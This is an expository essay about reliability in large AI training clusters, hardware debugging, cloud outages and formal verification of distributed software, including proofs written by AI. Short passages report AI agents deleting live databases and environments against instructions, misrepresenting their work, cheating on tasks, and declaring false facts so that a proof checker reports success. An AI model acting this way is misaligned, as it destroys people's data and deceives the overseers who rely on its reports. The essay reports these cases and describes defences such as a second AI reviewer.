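With a failure every 3.1 hours and saves that take a minute, the cluster should save about every 19 minutes, and it loses about 10 percent of its time. For a million GPUs that fail every three minutes, the rule gives a save every two and a half minutes and a loss of 81 percent. The approximation breaks down when failures are this frequent, but a more exact calculation still gives a loss of about 60 percent. If a save takes one second, the cluster can save every 19 seconds and the loss returns to about 10 percent. The fraction of time lost depends only on the ratio of the save time to the time between failures, so a cluster with 60 times as many GPUs needs saves that are 60 times as fast to keep the same loss.

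This leaves out the time to restart, which is the bigger problem in practice. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time. Larger clusters also restart more slowly. Connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200. A cluster that failed every three minutes and needed ten minutes to restart would make almost no progress.

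To avoid restarting everything after a failure, they divided 98,304 GPUs in four buildings into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group goes offline for repairs and the other 11 continue. A consensus service tracks which groups are healthy. A returning group copies the current parameters from a healthy group while the others train, then contributes a correction of zero to that step's total. Every group then applies the same total to the same parameters, so all 12 copies match again. The parameters are copied directly between the memories of running machines, so the returning group does not need a recent save from slow storage.

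Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises useful time from 44 to 80 percent, assuming that each failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes in total. In their only full-scale test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when they shut down a group and for another 100 seconds when the group returned. With stalls that long, useful time would be about 72 percent. They traced half of the first stall to two avoidable causes and found solutions, but had not yet repeated the test. They had to judge model quality from runs with 256 GPUs, in which repeated failures made no distinguishable difference by the end of training.

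Most of the obstacles here were engineering problems. GPUs inevitably wear out, but design determines how long a restart takes and how many machines one failure stops. More skilled work, by people or AI, could probably reduce both further.

### How communication limits a training run

Even a cluster that never failed could become too large to use well, because its GPUs have to exchange data. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could become if it had to finish in three months. They measured size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest run at that time had used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

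Bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, becomes a limit first. When more GPUs share the same model, each does a smaller piece of every calculation and less arithmetic for each number it fetches from elsewhere. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with the GPUs and networks of 2024, chips would begin to spend much of their time waiting for data in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A company could still do larger runs by buying more equipment and using it less efficiently.

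It could not get past the limit set by latency, the delay before a result is available however little data there is. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Training passes each batch of data forward through all the layers and then back again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers with two calculations in each direction, so a batch takes 400 calculations that must follow one another. Each needs at least 9 microseconds, partly to start the work on the chip and partly to send the result to other chips. (Light would cover nearly 2 km of fiber in that time, so within one building the distance itself contributes little.)

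A batch therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion batches in three months. With 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, the model can train on at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model of about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, so the whole run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph connect this limit to Amdahl's law, since the layers and batches must be processed in order and extra GPUs can't shorten that sequence.

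*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If it kept growing at that rate from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, the largest runs would reach the bandwidth limit around 2028 and the latency limit around 2033.

Both dates could be far too early, because the limits depend heavily on how people design and train models. In the latency calculation, the maximum size of a training run grows with the square of the batch size and of the training time, and shrinks with the square of the number of layers and of the delay per calculation. Doubling the batch size, halving the number of layers, or training for six months instead of three would each allow a run four times as large, though longer training would delay any research that depends on the finished model.

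Better hardware would help most if several parts improved together. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, cutting every delay tenfold raised the training run size at which chips begin to sit idle from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting all the GPUs with the fast links that normally join only the eight in one server raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹.

Larger batches could make a much bigger difference. Training uses each batch to estimate which way the parameters should move, and beyond the "critical batch size", extra data hardly improves the estimate. This critical size seems to grow as models get better, but nobody knows how quickly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with roughly the sixth root of the training computation, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported something closer to the cube root. If DeepSeek's figure holds for the largest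 models, chips would not begin to sit idle until training runs reached about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the first estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

So the forecast depends mostly on an open question about how models learn, and partly on how well wide models with few layers would perform. AI researchers could investigate both with small experiments. Even if the results were favorable, paying for the training run would remain a problem. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

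### Training in separate groups

Another way to reduce communication is to let parts of a cluster work alone for longer, which also makes it easier to use several distant sites. The main difficulty with such sites is the volume of data. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its corrections fill 4 terabytes, and in ordinary training every group has to exchange its corrections after every step. The delay would hardly matter, because a signal needs 56 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, while a step in their runs takes about 20 seconds.

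In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a fixed number of steps. The learners then average the changes in their parameters and apply the result as a single update, giving some weight to the direction of earlier updates. Doing this every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data they send to one twenty-fourth. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues, so the network never carries the whole model at once. In both versions, a slow or broken learner still delays the others.

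Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program merges fragments from whichever learners are ready, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies another learner's state and carries on. Douillard and colleagues compare the change to the choice between consistency and availability in the CAP theorem. Ordinary training keeps every copy of the model identical and stops when a part fails, whereas their method keeps going with copies that differ slightly. Training seems to tolerate these differences well, although a bank could not accept them between copies of an account.

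They tested this with simulated failures, assuming each chip fails once a year. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would then have a failure about every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of time the cluster spent on useful work. After a failure, an "elastic" system has to pause briefly to reorganize, but it can then continue with fewer chips.

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
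|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Splitting a cluster into eight learners therefore has about the same effect on useful time as making the cluster eight times smaller. Model quality barely fell. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained under the failures of the 1.2-million-chip case, averaged 69.8 percent on text tests and 58.6 percent on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent for ordinary training without failures.

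These experiments actually ran on thousands of chips, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters, while Salpekar and colleagues trained one with several trillion. Douillard and colleagues also found that making learners too independent can hurt performance. In a test that mixed faster and slower chips, merging as soon as any one learner was ready lowered the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Waiting briefly for more learners raised it to 37.0 percent without leaving any chips idle.

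The method does not remove the latency limit, because each learner still has to pass every batch through the layers in order. It would raise that limit only if many learners training in parallel could make as much progress as one learner with much larger batches, which depends on the open question about batch size.

### What extra copies do not cure

Restarting and regrouping help only if the system detects the failure. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result with no sign of an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause during the Llama 3 run, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Heavy use can expose defects that did not appear in factory tests.

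Groups in a training run do not detect such errors in one another. They work on different data, so their corrections should differ, and the cluster averages the corrections instead of taking a majority vote. A wrong value in one group can therefore spread to every copy of the model.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained the same models on each of these machines and on a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference was an error. When they trained models from scratch, the usual measure of progress looked the same on all the machines, but the parameters on the faulty ones gradually drifted from the correct values.

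This drift was often harmless. When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model to particular tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models that scored about as well as the one from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been reordered. But on one machine, the model's errors jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question on one test wrong. In a run on thousands of machines, a single faulty machine would have less effect, but more machines could be faulty.

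Ma and colleagues added checksums to the calculations, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest having a spare group repeat the work of one other group at a time and comparing the results. This form of von Neumann's redundancy needs less extra hardware, but it misses errors in any group that it isn't checking at the time. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead watch for suspicious changes to the parameters and repeat the latest step when they see one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it can catch only errors large enough to look suspicious. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a defense that kept results close to normal when faults were sparse, and kept training working when faults were frequent enough to make unprotected training fail.

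Diagnosis is the part of this problem where skilled work is clearly scarce. In Salpekar and colleagues' 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers eventually traced to seven servers. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. AI systems could probably speed up these investigations considerably. But finding an error that nobody suspects still requires repeating some calculations, which takes computing time whether a person or an AI designs the check.

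Redundancy helps much less when failures are correlated. Suppose a component fails 1 percent of the time, and one in every hundred of those failures has a cause that affects every copy at once. Such a shared failure happens once in 10,000 uses. With 11 copies and a perfect vote, independent failures would produce a wrong answer about four times in 10 billion uses. Shared failures would still produce a wrong answer once in 10,000 uses, and adding more copies would not change that.

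Meta's clusters have had several problems of this kind. A bug in the built-in software of some storage drives made them stop accepting new data, and a spare drive with the same software would have had the same bug. The GPUs in the Llama 3 cluster also depended on the same electricity grid. When they all paused or resumed together, power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once, close to what the grid could handle. Salpekar and colleagues' larger cluster had equipment to smooth out such changes, and this equipment accounted for 45 seconds of the stall in their test. Software bugs caused another 7 percent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job.

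The simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo leave out such events because they draw each chip's failure at random. The figure of 88 percent useful time for 1.2 million chips therefore assumes, as von Neumann's result does, that failures are independent. All the learners also rely on the central program that merges their work. Douillard and colleagues run this program on ordinary processors, which they consider very stable, but a bug in the program could affect every learner.

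Engineers can reduce correlated failure by making the copies less alike, with parts from different suppliers, separate power supplies or different software. Decoupled DiLoCo can already combine two generations of Google's chips in one run, so a defect in one generation need not stop the other. Its learners still run the same training program, and writing a second one independently would take a lot of skilled work. AI could greatly reduce that work, but if one AI system wrote both programs, it might make the same mistake in each.

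## Faults nobody predicted: a new computer and a cloud outage

Most failures in a training cluster are of known types, so engineers can plan for them. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody predicted, and then someone has to find the fault before anyone can repair it. How much AI could shorten that search depends on how much of the search is thinking rather than experiment.

### Five faults in a server rack

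Bryan Cantrill co-founded Oxide, a company that designs racks of servers, including their circuit boards, network switch and start-up software. In his 2023 conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, he replied to people who fear that a superintelligent AI could engineer weapons and wipe out humanity. He argued that engineering takes more than intelligence, and described five faults that Oxide had to find before its product worked.

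On the first server boards, the processor went through its start-up sequence, waited 1.25 seconds and reset itself, over and over. AMD, which makes the processor, had not seen anything quite like it. The power supply did well when tested with AMD's test device, which plugs into the processor's socket.

Oxide and Friends' *Tales from the Bringup Lab* (2021), an episode of the company's podcast, describes the theories that failed. One was that the processor was resetting because of a pin for resetting the computer from a keyboard, a feature left over from older machines. According to AMD's documents, an unused pin could stay unconnected. An engineer tested the theory by soldering a very fine wire to the pin from underneath the socket, but the pin was not the cause. The team then found a real defect, a 100-millivolt drop on a 0.9-volt supply, and fixed it with a layer of copper tape. AMD was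 impressed by how steady the power became, but the processor kept resetting.

Meanwhile, a colleague on the other side of the country was removing parts from a working AMD reference board, trying to make it fail in the same way. He took off about 40 components and it still started, which ruled out several theories. Someone also dropped a probe on a live board and destroyed it, so the team had to repeat days of modifications on another.

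The answer came when an AMD engineer happened to mention a support ticket about a missing message that could cause repeated resets. When the processor requests a different voltage, the voltage regulator should make the change and then send a confirmation. Oxide's regulator changed the voltage correctly and kept sending routine readings, but never sent the confirmation. AMD's test device could capture these messages but did not check for the missing one. After Renesas, which makes the regulator, supplied newer software, the processor began to load its code. Cantrill says the search took weeks. The team still had to fix two swapped data lines and a copying error in its own code, and then replace a broken jumper wire that kept anyone from typing commands.

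The server's network chip would not start either. The vendor reviewed the design and thought it should work, and one of Oxide's best engineers spent a week on the problem without progress. This time, an engineer found the cause by altering working boards with the same chip, step by step, until they reproduced the fault (Oxide and Friends, *More Tales from the Bringup Lab*, 2022). Oxide's board needed a stronger resistor on the connection that sets how the chip behaves when it starts.

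Once the chip started, its connection to the processor was unreliable, sometimes using only some of its data lanes or running at the wrong speed. Oxide's engineers decoded the stages the connection went through and discovered that the chip needed to be reset twice. Oxide had written its own start-up software, which sent only one reset. Conventional software had been sending two for generations, probably because of some device from the 1980s or 1990s, so other manufacturers had no reason to notice the problem. According to Cantrill, the vendor confirmed that its network chips had behaved this way for 19 years.

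The fourth fault was much easier to find. A new version of a small circuit board did not work at all, and the engineers first suspected their changes to the layout. They discovered in about 80 minutes that the factory had loaded a reel of the wrong part. Correcting 1,200 boards then took 96 hours, more than 70 times as long as the diagnosis.

### The memory that flickered

The last fault was in software and took about a week to find. In 2023 Oxide was updating about a dozen servers in its office, and two then failed to start because their software was corrupt. A second attempt worked. Oxide and Friends' *Adventures in Data Corruption* describes how the engineers investigated anyway, adding two checks to the installer, one on the data as it arrived over the network and one after it had been written to disk. They expected the second check to fail, but the first one did, because the data already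 contained long stretches of zeros when it arrived.

The engineers could now reproduce the fault in 10 to 15 percent of attempts. Another engineer changed the program to stop and print the data whenever it found such a stretch of zeros. The program reported zeros, then printed the correct data. The memory seemed to alternate between right and wrong contents, even after the engineers paused the program for a minute and moved it to processor cores it had never used. The fault did not appear under Linux or macOS.

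Adam Leventhal, one of the engineers, then noticed that the bad addresses all lay within a span of about 600 kilobytes in a region of nearly two gigabytes. He had no idea what this meant and hesitated to mention it, but a colleague recognized the addresses. Oxide's operating system used them briefly at start-up for a temporary disk held in memory. It was then supposed to delete the entry recording the disk's location, but a bug had left the entry in place. Deleting it stopped the corruption but didn't explain it, since the entry should never have affected ordinary programs.

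The fault came from the way processors save time. A processor uses a table to translate each of a program's memory addresses into a physical location, and it keeps recent results for reuse. It also predicts which results it will need and fetches them early. At certain moments the leftover entry was visible, and AMD's processor sometimes fetched it early. When the operating system later copied network data to a program at the same address, the data went to the wrong place. The printout looked correct probably because printing also went through the operating system, which could read the data back from that wrong place. The team confirmed the theory by switching off the predictions. The fault became much rarer when they did this for data, and disappeared when they did it for instructions as well.

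In his talk, Cantrill presents this mainly as a disagreement with AMD, which does not consider the behavior a flaw. Oxide and Friends gives a more balanced account, in which Oxide's own leftover entry was half the cause.

### Is intelligence enough?

Cantrill concludes that intelligence alone does not solve problems like these. The documents were wrong or incomplete, and the fixes were often changes that should have made no difference. He credits his team's resilience, teamwork, rigor, optimism and curiosity for solving the problems, and he infers that AI can be a useful tool for engineers but cannot engineer by itself.

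The cases support the first part of this well. Thinking about AMD's documents would never have revealed an error in Renesas's software. But thinking can sometimes repair a bad document. Oxide once received two codes from a supplier for a setting on a power converter. The converter rejected one code, and the other limited the converter's output so much that a server could not start. The engineers worked out how the codes were constructed and calculated the right one, which was one of the supplier's codes with its two bytes swapped.

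Cantrill's conclusion about AI does not follow. Oxide's engineers succeeded because they could measure, alter parts and try again, and an AI with instruments and either robots or helpful people could do the same. He gives no reason why a machine could not persist for weeks or investigate a number that looks odd. He points out that AI has no arms or legs, which matters for soldering but would not have stopped it from finding the memory fault.

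Several of the breakthroughs also depended on people's memories. One person recalled a support ticket, and another recognized an address. Cantrill suspected the processor's guessing partly because he had met a similar problem with an Intel chip in the late 1990s. An AI that had read every vendor's support tickets might have suggested the missing confirmation on the first day. The obstacle would then be getting access to those tickets, which belong to different companies.

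Experiments would still take time. If a fault appears in 10 percent of runs, engineers need 44 clean runs in a row before the chance that they missed it falls below 1 percent. If it appears in one run in a thousand, they need about 4,600. More machines can share these runs, but choosing the next experiment usually requires the result of the last one. Some faults also take a long time to appear. Oxide and Friends reports that in one customer's rack, the small control processors in all the servers stopped responding at once after the rack had been running for several months. Tests lasting a few days could easily have missed this fault.

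### How one empty record disabled a cloud

Unlike Oxide's engineers, who could stop their machines and experiment, operators of a large online service have to find faults while customers are using it and the damage is spreading. Amazon's report on the failure of its DynamoDB database in October 2025 describes such a case. Many of Amazon's other services depend on DynamoDB, and programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

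Two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's directory records up to date in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. A planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic, and three identical enactors applied the plans. The enactors ran independently in separate groups of data centers so that if one failed, the others could continue.

On the night of October 19, one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, that check was out of date. Meanwhile, a second enactor had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The slow enactor replaced the new plan with its old one, and the second enactor then deleted that old plan. This removed every address from the main record and left it in a state that no enactor could repair.

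From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25, but by then the failure had spread to the system that starts new virtual machines. That system holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it, and many leases had expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, and the system stopped making progress.

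Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. A backlog then built up of network settings for newly started machines. Machines that were working but not yet fully connected failed automatic health checks and were removed from service. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. Launches of new machines did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the failure began.

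Faster diagnosis would have shortened the 14-hour outage by far more than the 50 minutes it took to find the cause, because the length of the later steps depended on the first. If someone had restored the record within a minute or two, few leases would have expired and most of the later trouble would probably never have happened. A simple application of Amdahl's law would limit the gain to about 6 percent, because it treats the length of the later steps as fixed. Machine-checked proofs are another approach, since they can rule out some timing errors before a system is running.

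### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems are bound to have such failures. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Sooner or later, small failures that would be harmless separately combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

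The DynamoDB failure fits this description closely. The three enactors existed to make the service more reliable, but an unplanned interaction between two of them caused the failure, without any machine having to break. Perrow had warned that safety devices and spare parts add new interactions.

He also thought that no organization could manage such systems fully, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while their tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had very few serious accidents even though the work was dangerous and complicated. On the carriers, people followed rank in routine operations, but when something went wrong, whoever knew most took charge.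 These high-reliability organizations also trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. Oxide's engineers treated a small error the same way when they investigated a fault that had vanished on the second attempt.

The dispute is hard to settle. Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, and his theory does not predict how often accidents should happen, so a good safety record does not refute it. The Berkeley group chose to study organizations with good records, so its work cannot show how often the same habits fail elsewhere. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons. Its safety record appeared excellent, but he found a long series of near misses and judged that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better.

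Both sides may exaggerate how fixed a system's complexity is. In *Andreessen's Folly*, a 2025 talk, Cantrill takes back his earlier claim that nothing could stop computer systems from becoming hopelessly complicated, and says that people can build better ones. But simplifying has its own risks. Oxide left out the old start-up software, and so discovered that its network chip needed two resets, which that software would have supplied.

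### How well AI finds faults

A very capable AI could read every log at once and respond within seconds, which is what a tightly coupled system needs. Early language models did poorly at diagnosing failures, however. In OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025 by researchers from Microsoft and several universities, models had to find the causes of 335 failures in three business software systems. The best model, Claude 3.5, solved about 11 percent with tools built for the task. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result doesn't show what current ones can do. The models also had only past records to work from and couldn't test their theories on a running system the way Oxide's engineers did.

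Narrower tools were already useful. In 2024 Meta described a system that first selected the recent code changes most likely to be relevant and then used a language model to rank them. In tests on past problems with Meta's main web software, it identified the cause 42 percent of the time, using only information available when the investigation began. A short list of possible causes can save hours, but the system could only identify recent code changes. It would not have helped with the DynamoDB failure, in which unlucky timing triggered a fault in old code.

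More recent evidence comes from AI research itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they completed tasks that take experts seconds. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging therefore remains a weakness, though it is unclear from these failures whether GPT-6 lacks reasoning, persistence or knowledge of OpenAI's own systems. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In debugging, a false report that a fault is fixed can be worse than no answer, because people stop looking for the fault.

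AI tools have also caused failures. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly indicated that the data could not be recovered. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system two months earlier. Kiro deleted the system's environment in order to recreate it, which interrupted a service for tracking cloud costs for 13 hours.

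Amazon blamed the engineers' permission settings and said that any tool or person could have caused the same interruption. That may be true, but an agent needs similar permissions to repair an outage quickly. Amazon responded by requiring a second reviewer for access to live systems. If that reviewer is a person, the rule also limits how fast an AI can act in an emergency.

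## Proving that distributed software is correct

The DynamoDB failure happened because a slow program and a fast one acted in one particular order. Each could have passed thousands of tests without that order coming up. Two machines that each take 10 steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three machines can in about 5.6 trillion. Lost or repeated messages add many more possibilities, and each test tries only one order, usually a common one.

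Even a published proof of a design doesn't guarantee that a program based on it is correct. MIT's *Lecture 15* (2026), a set of course notes, gives the example of a student whose version of the Raft protocol passed every test, and who points out that Raft comes with a proof. The program may still be wrong, because the tests are incomplete, the proof could contain a mistake, and the proof covers the protocol rather than the student's code.

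### Model checking and proof

Both methods start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of the system and checks every state it can reach. If a state violates the specification, the checker prints the steps that led there. This can expose mistakes that careful readers miss. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues report in *IronFleet* (2015) that the designers of Chord, a method for finding data across many machines, had published a proof of it, but model checking showed that Chord maintained none of the properties claimed for it.

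The number of possible states grows so fast with the system's size that engineers usually check only a tiny version, with perhaps three machines and a few messages. This check would miss a fault that needs five machines to occur. The AI-designed protocols in *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* are likewise guaranteed correct only for a fixed number of processes.

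A machine-checked proof can cover any number of computers running for any length of time. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a program checks each step. The proof usually relies on an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the system starts and stays true after every action the system can take. The statement is therefore always true, so nobody has to list the possible orders of events.

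Invariants establish safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. A system that does nothing can be safe, so engineers also want liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens, which is generally harder to prove.

### A lock that expires

Many systems use locks that expire, so that a machine that crashes while holding one doesn't block the others forever. Suppose a server lends out such a lock. The borrower starts timing when it sends its request and stops using the lock after 10 seconds on its own clock. It ignores any reply that takes longer than that to arrive. The server starts timing when it grants the request and lends the lock to nobody else until 11 seconds have passed on its own clock. The property to prove is that no two machines ever hold the lock at once.

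Assume that every clock runs fast or slow by at most a fraction ρ. A slow clock takes up to 10/(1 − ρ) real seconds to count 10, and a fast one needs at least 11/(1 + ρ) to count 11. The borrower started timing first, so it always stops before the server lends the lock again if

10/(1 − ρ) < 11/(1 + ρ)

This is true when ρ is less than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Slow messages can't break the property, because they only use up the borrower's own time.

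Now suppose the clocks are off by 10 percent. The borrower's slow clock takes 11.1 real seconds to count 10 seconds, while the server's fast clock counts 11 seconds in 10 real seconds. The server can therefore lend the lock to a second machine 1.1 seconds before the first gives it up. Computer clocks normally drift by much less than this, but a clock that stops, or jumps forward when someone corrects it, can cause the same failure.

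A machine-checked proof also needs an invariant, and the property itself is too weak to serve as one. If one machine holds the lock but the server has no record of lending it, the property is true, yet the server could make it false in its next step by lending the lock again. A stronger statement rules this out: for every unexpired grant, received or still on its way, the server has a record of the loan and a timer that will outlast the borrower's. Every step keeps this true as long as the clocks stay within the limit and the server never loses its record of a loan. A server that lost its records in a restart could break the property even with perfect clocks.

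The invariant for a real protocol can be much harder to find. According to *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026), a researcher's blog post, several recent doctoral theses focused entirely on automating this search, but their methods still usually fail on protocols beyond a moderate size.

### What proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, reports verifying 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C code with 200,000 lines of proof. Figures for the effort vary with what they include. The group's total of about 25 person-years covers design, documentation and programming as well as proof. *Prediction* (Martin Kleppmann, 2025) puts the proof at 20 person-years, or half a day's work per line of code. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) gives about 11 person-years for the part of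 the proof specific to seL4.

That proof concerned a single machine. Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research spent about 3.7 person-years developing their IronFleet method and building two distributed systems with it. One was a library that uses Paxos to replicate a service, and the other was a database spread over several machines. Together they needed 5,114 lines of code, 39,253 lines of proof and 1,400 lines of specification. Both worked the first time anyone ran them, apart from unverified pieces such as the client program. The replication library's peak speed was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified competitor's.

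Proving the library's liveness took more than twice as many lines as proving that its protocol met the specification. The liveness proof assumes that messages eventually arrive on time, because the impossibility theorems show that liveness can't be guaranteed without some such assumption.

Verdi, another system from 2015, lets programmers prove a program correct for an idealized network. A conversion method, itself proved correct, then turns the program into a version that can tolerate failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists Verdi's Raft system at 54,000 lines of OCaml and Coq, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Verdi's proofs cover safety but not liveness.

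### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems, argued in December 2025 that AI would make such proofs common. For most software, he wrote, the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of proving the code correct, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. But language models were becoming good at writing proofs, and their errors matter little because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. He added that AI increases demand for proofs because people would rather not review all the code it writes. He expected culture to become a bigger obstacle than technology.

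At the time, experts still had to guide the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps independently but needed a human "project manager". Within months, AI systems were completing much longer proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct. The researchers gave it high-level guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof. In *APAS-VERUS* (2026), Milnes used AI to write and verify all 121 variants of the algorithms in a textbook, 81 of them parallel.

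Distributed protocols are a harder test. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier AI provers for Coq had been tested almost entirely on sequential programs. In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs*, Claude Opus 4.6 received a 12-part invariant for a simplified version of Raft and had to prove that every step of the protocol preserves it, which involved more than 2,500 separate obligations. The model spent no more than about 40 minutes on any part and needed little or no human help. The author estimates that such a proof used to take a capable graduate student months. However, the invariant came from earlier research by people, and the web contains a great deal about Raft, including proofs in other languages.

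In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI write the program as well as the proof. Their system develops the two together and learns from failed attempts. It met all seven distributed-database specifications they tried, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. They estimate that this is 200 times faster than experts. Ordinary coding agents met two. Some of the system's programs ran up to three times as fast as published verified systems.

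*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection. It started with 16,459 pairs, each with a specification and a property the specification should have. Engineers had written these in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. A conventional program translated 5,160 of the pairs into usable problems for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Claude Opus then proved 3,094 of them. In a sample of 492, the proofs cost about $2 each.

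They also gave 40 of the problems to eleven models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40, while DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, solved seven. The models did worst on liveness problems, producing 58 of a possible 110 solutions, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other three types.

These proofs are about models of systems rather than running code, and some of the 2,066 unproved properties may be false. Strelbytska and colleagues can't reliably tell a false property from a true one that is hard to prove. Greater intelligence would settle more cases but never all of them, because logicians have shown that no procedure can answer every question of this kind.

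Kleppmann's point about the checker also needs a qualification, because Verus lets programmers declare facts without proving them. This is useful for describing hardware, but an AI can misuse it by declaring something false. Any conclusion then follows, and Verus will report success. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for such declarations and for changes to the problem, and had a second AI review the work. In one run, the first AI claimed that a property was false, the reviewer rejected the claim, and the first AI then proved the property.

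*Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* remains skeptical that proof is usually worth the trouble. It argues that model checking a reasonably large version of a system is often a better use of effort and is easier to repeat when the design changes. It also doubts that people will ever prove much about running systems, or care to. AI weakens the first objection because it can redo a proof after each change, and the seven databases weaken the second. Practice has been slow to change, though. According to *Federated Formal Verification* (2026), the Raft libraries used in production still have no published machine-checked proofs.

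### Where the proofs stop

Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems: IronFleet's replication library, Verdi's Raft and a database called Chapar. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools.

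Most of the shim bugs came from mistaken assumptions. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a complete request, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. It also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps lost data. A machine more than 500,000 requests behind could also crash the leader while trying to catch up. The code responsible for that bug came from the verified part, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

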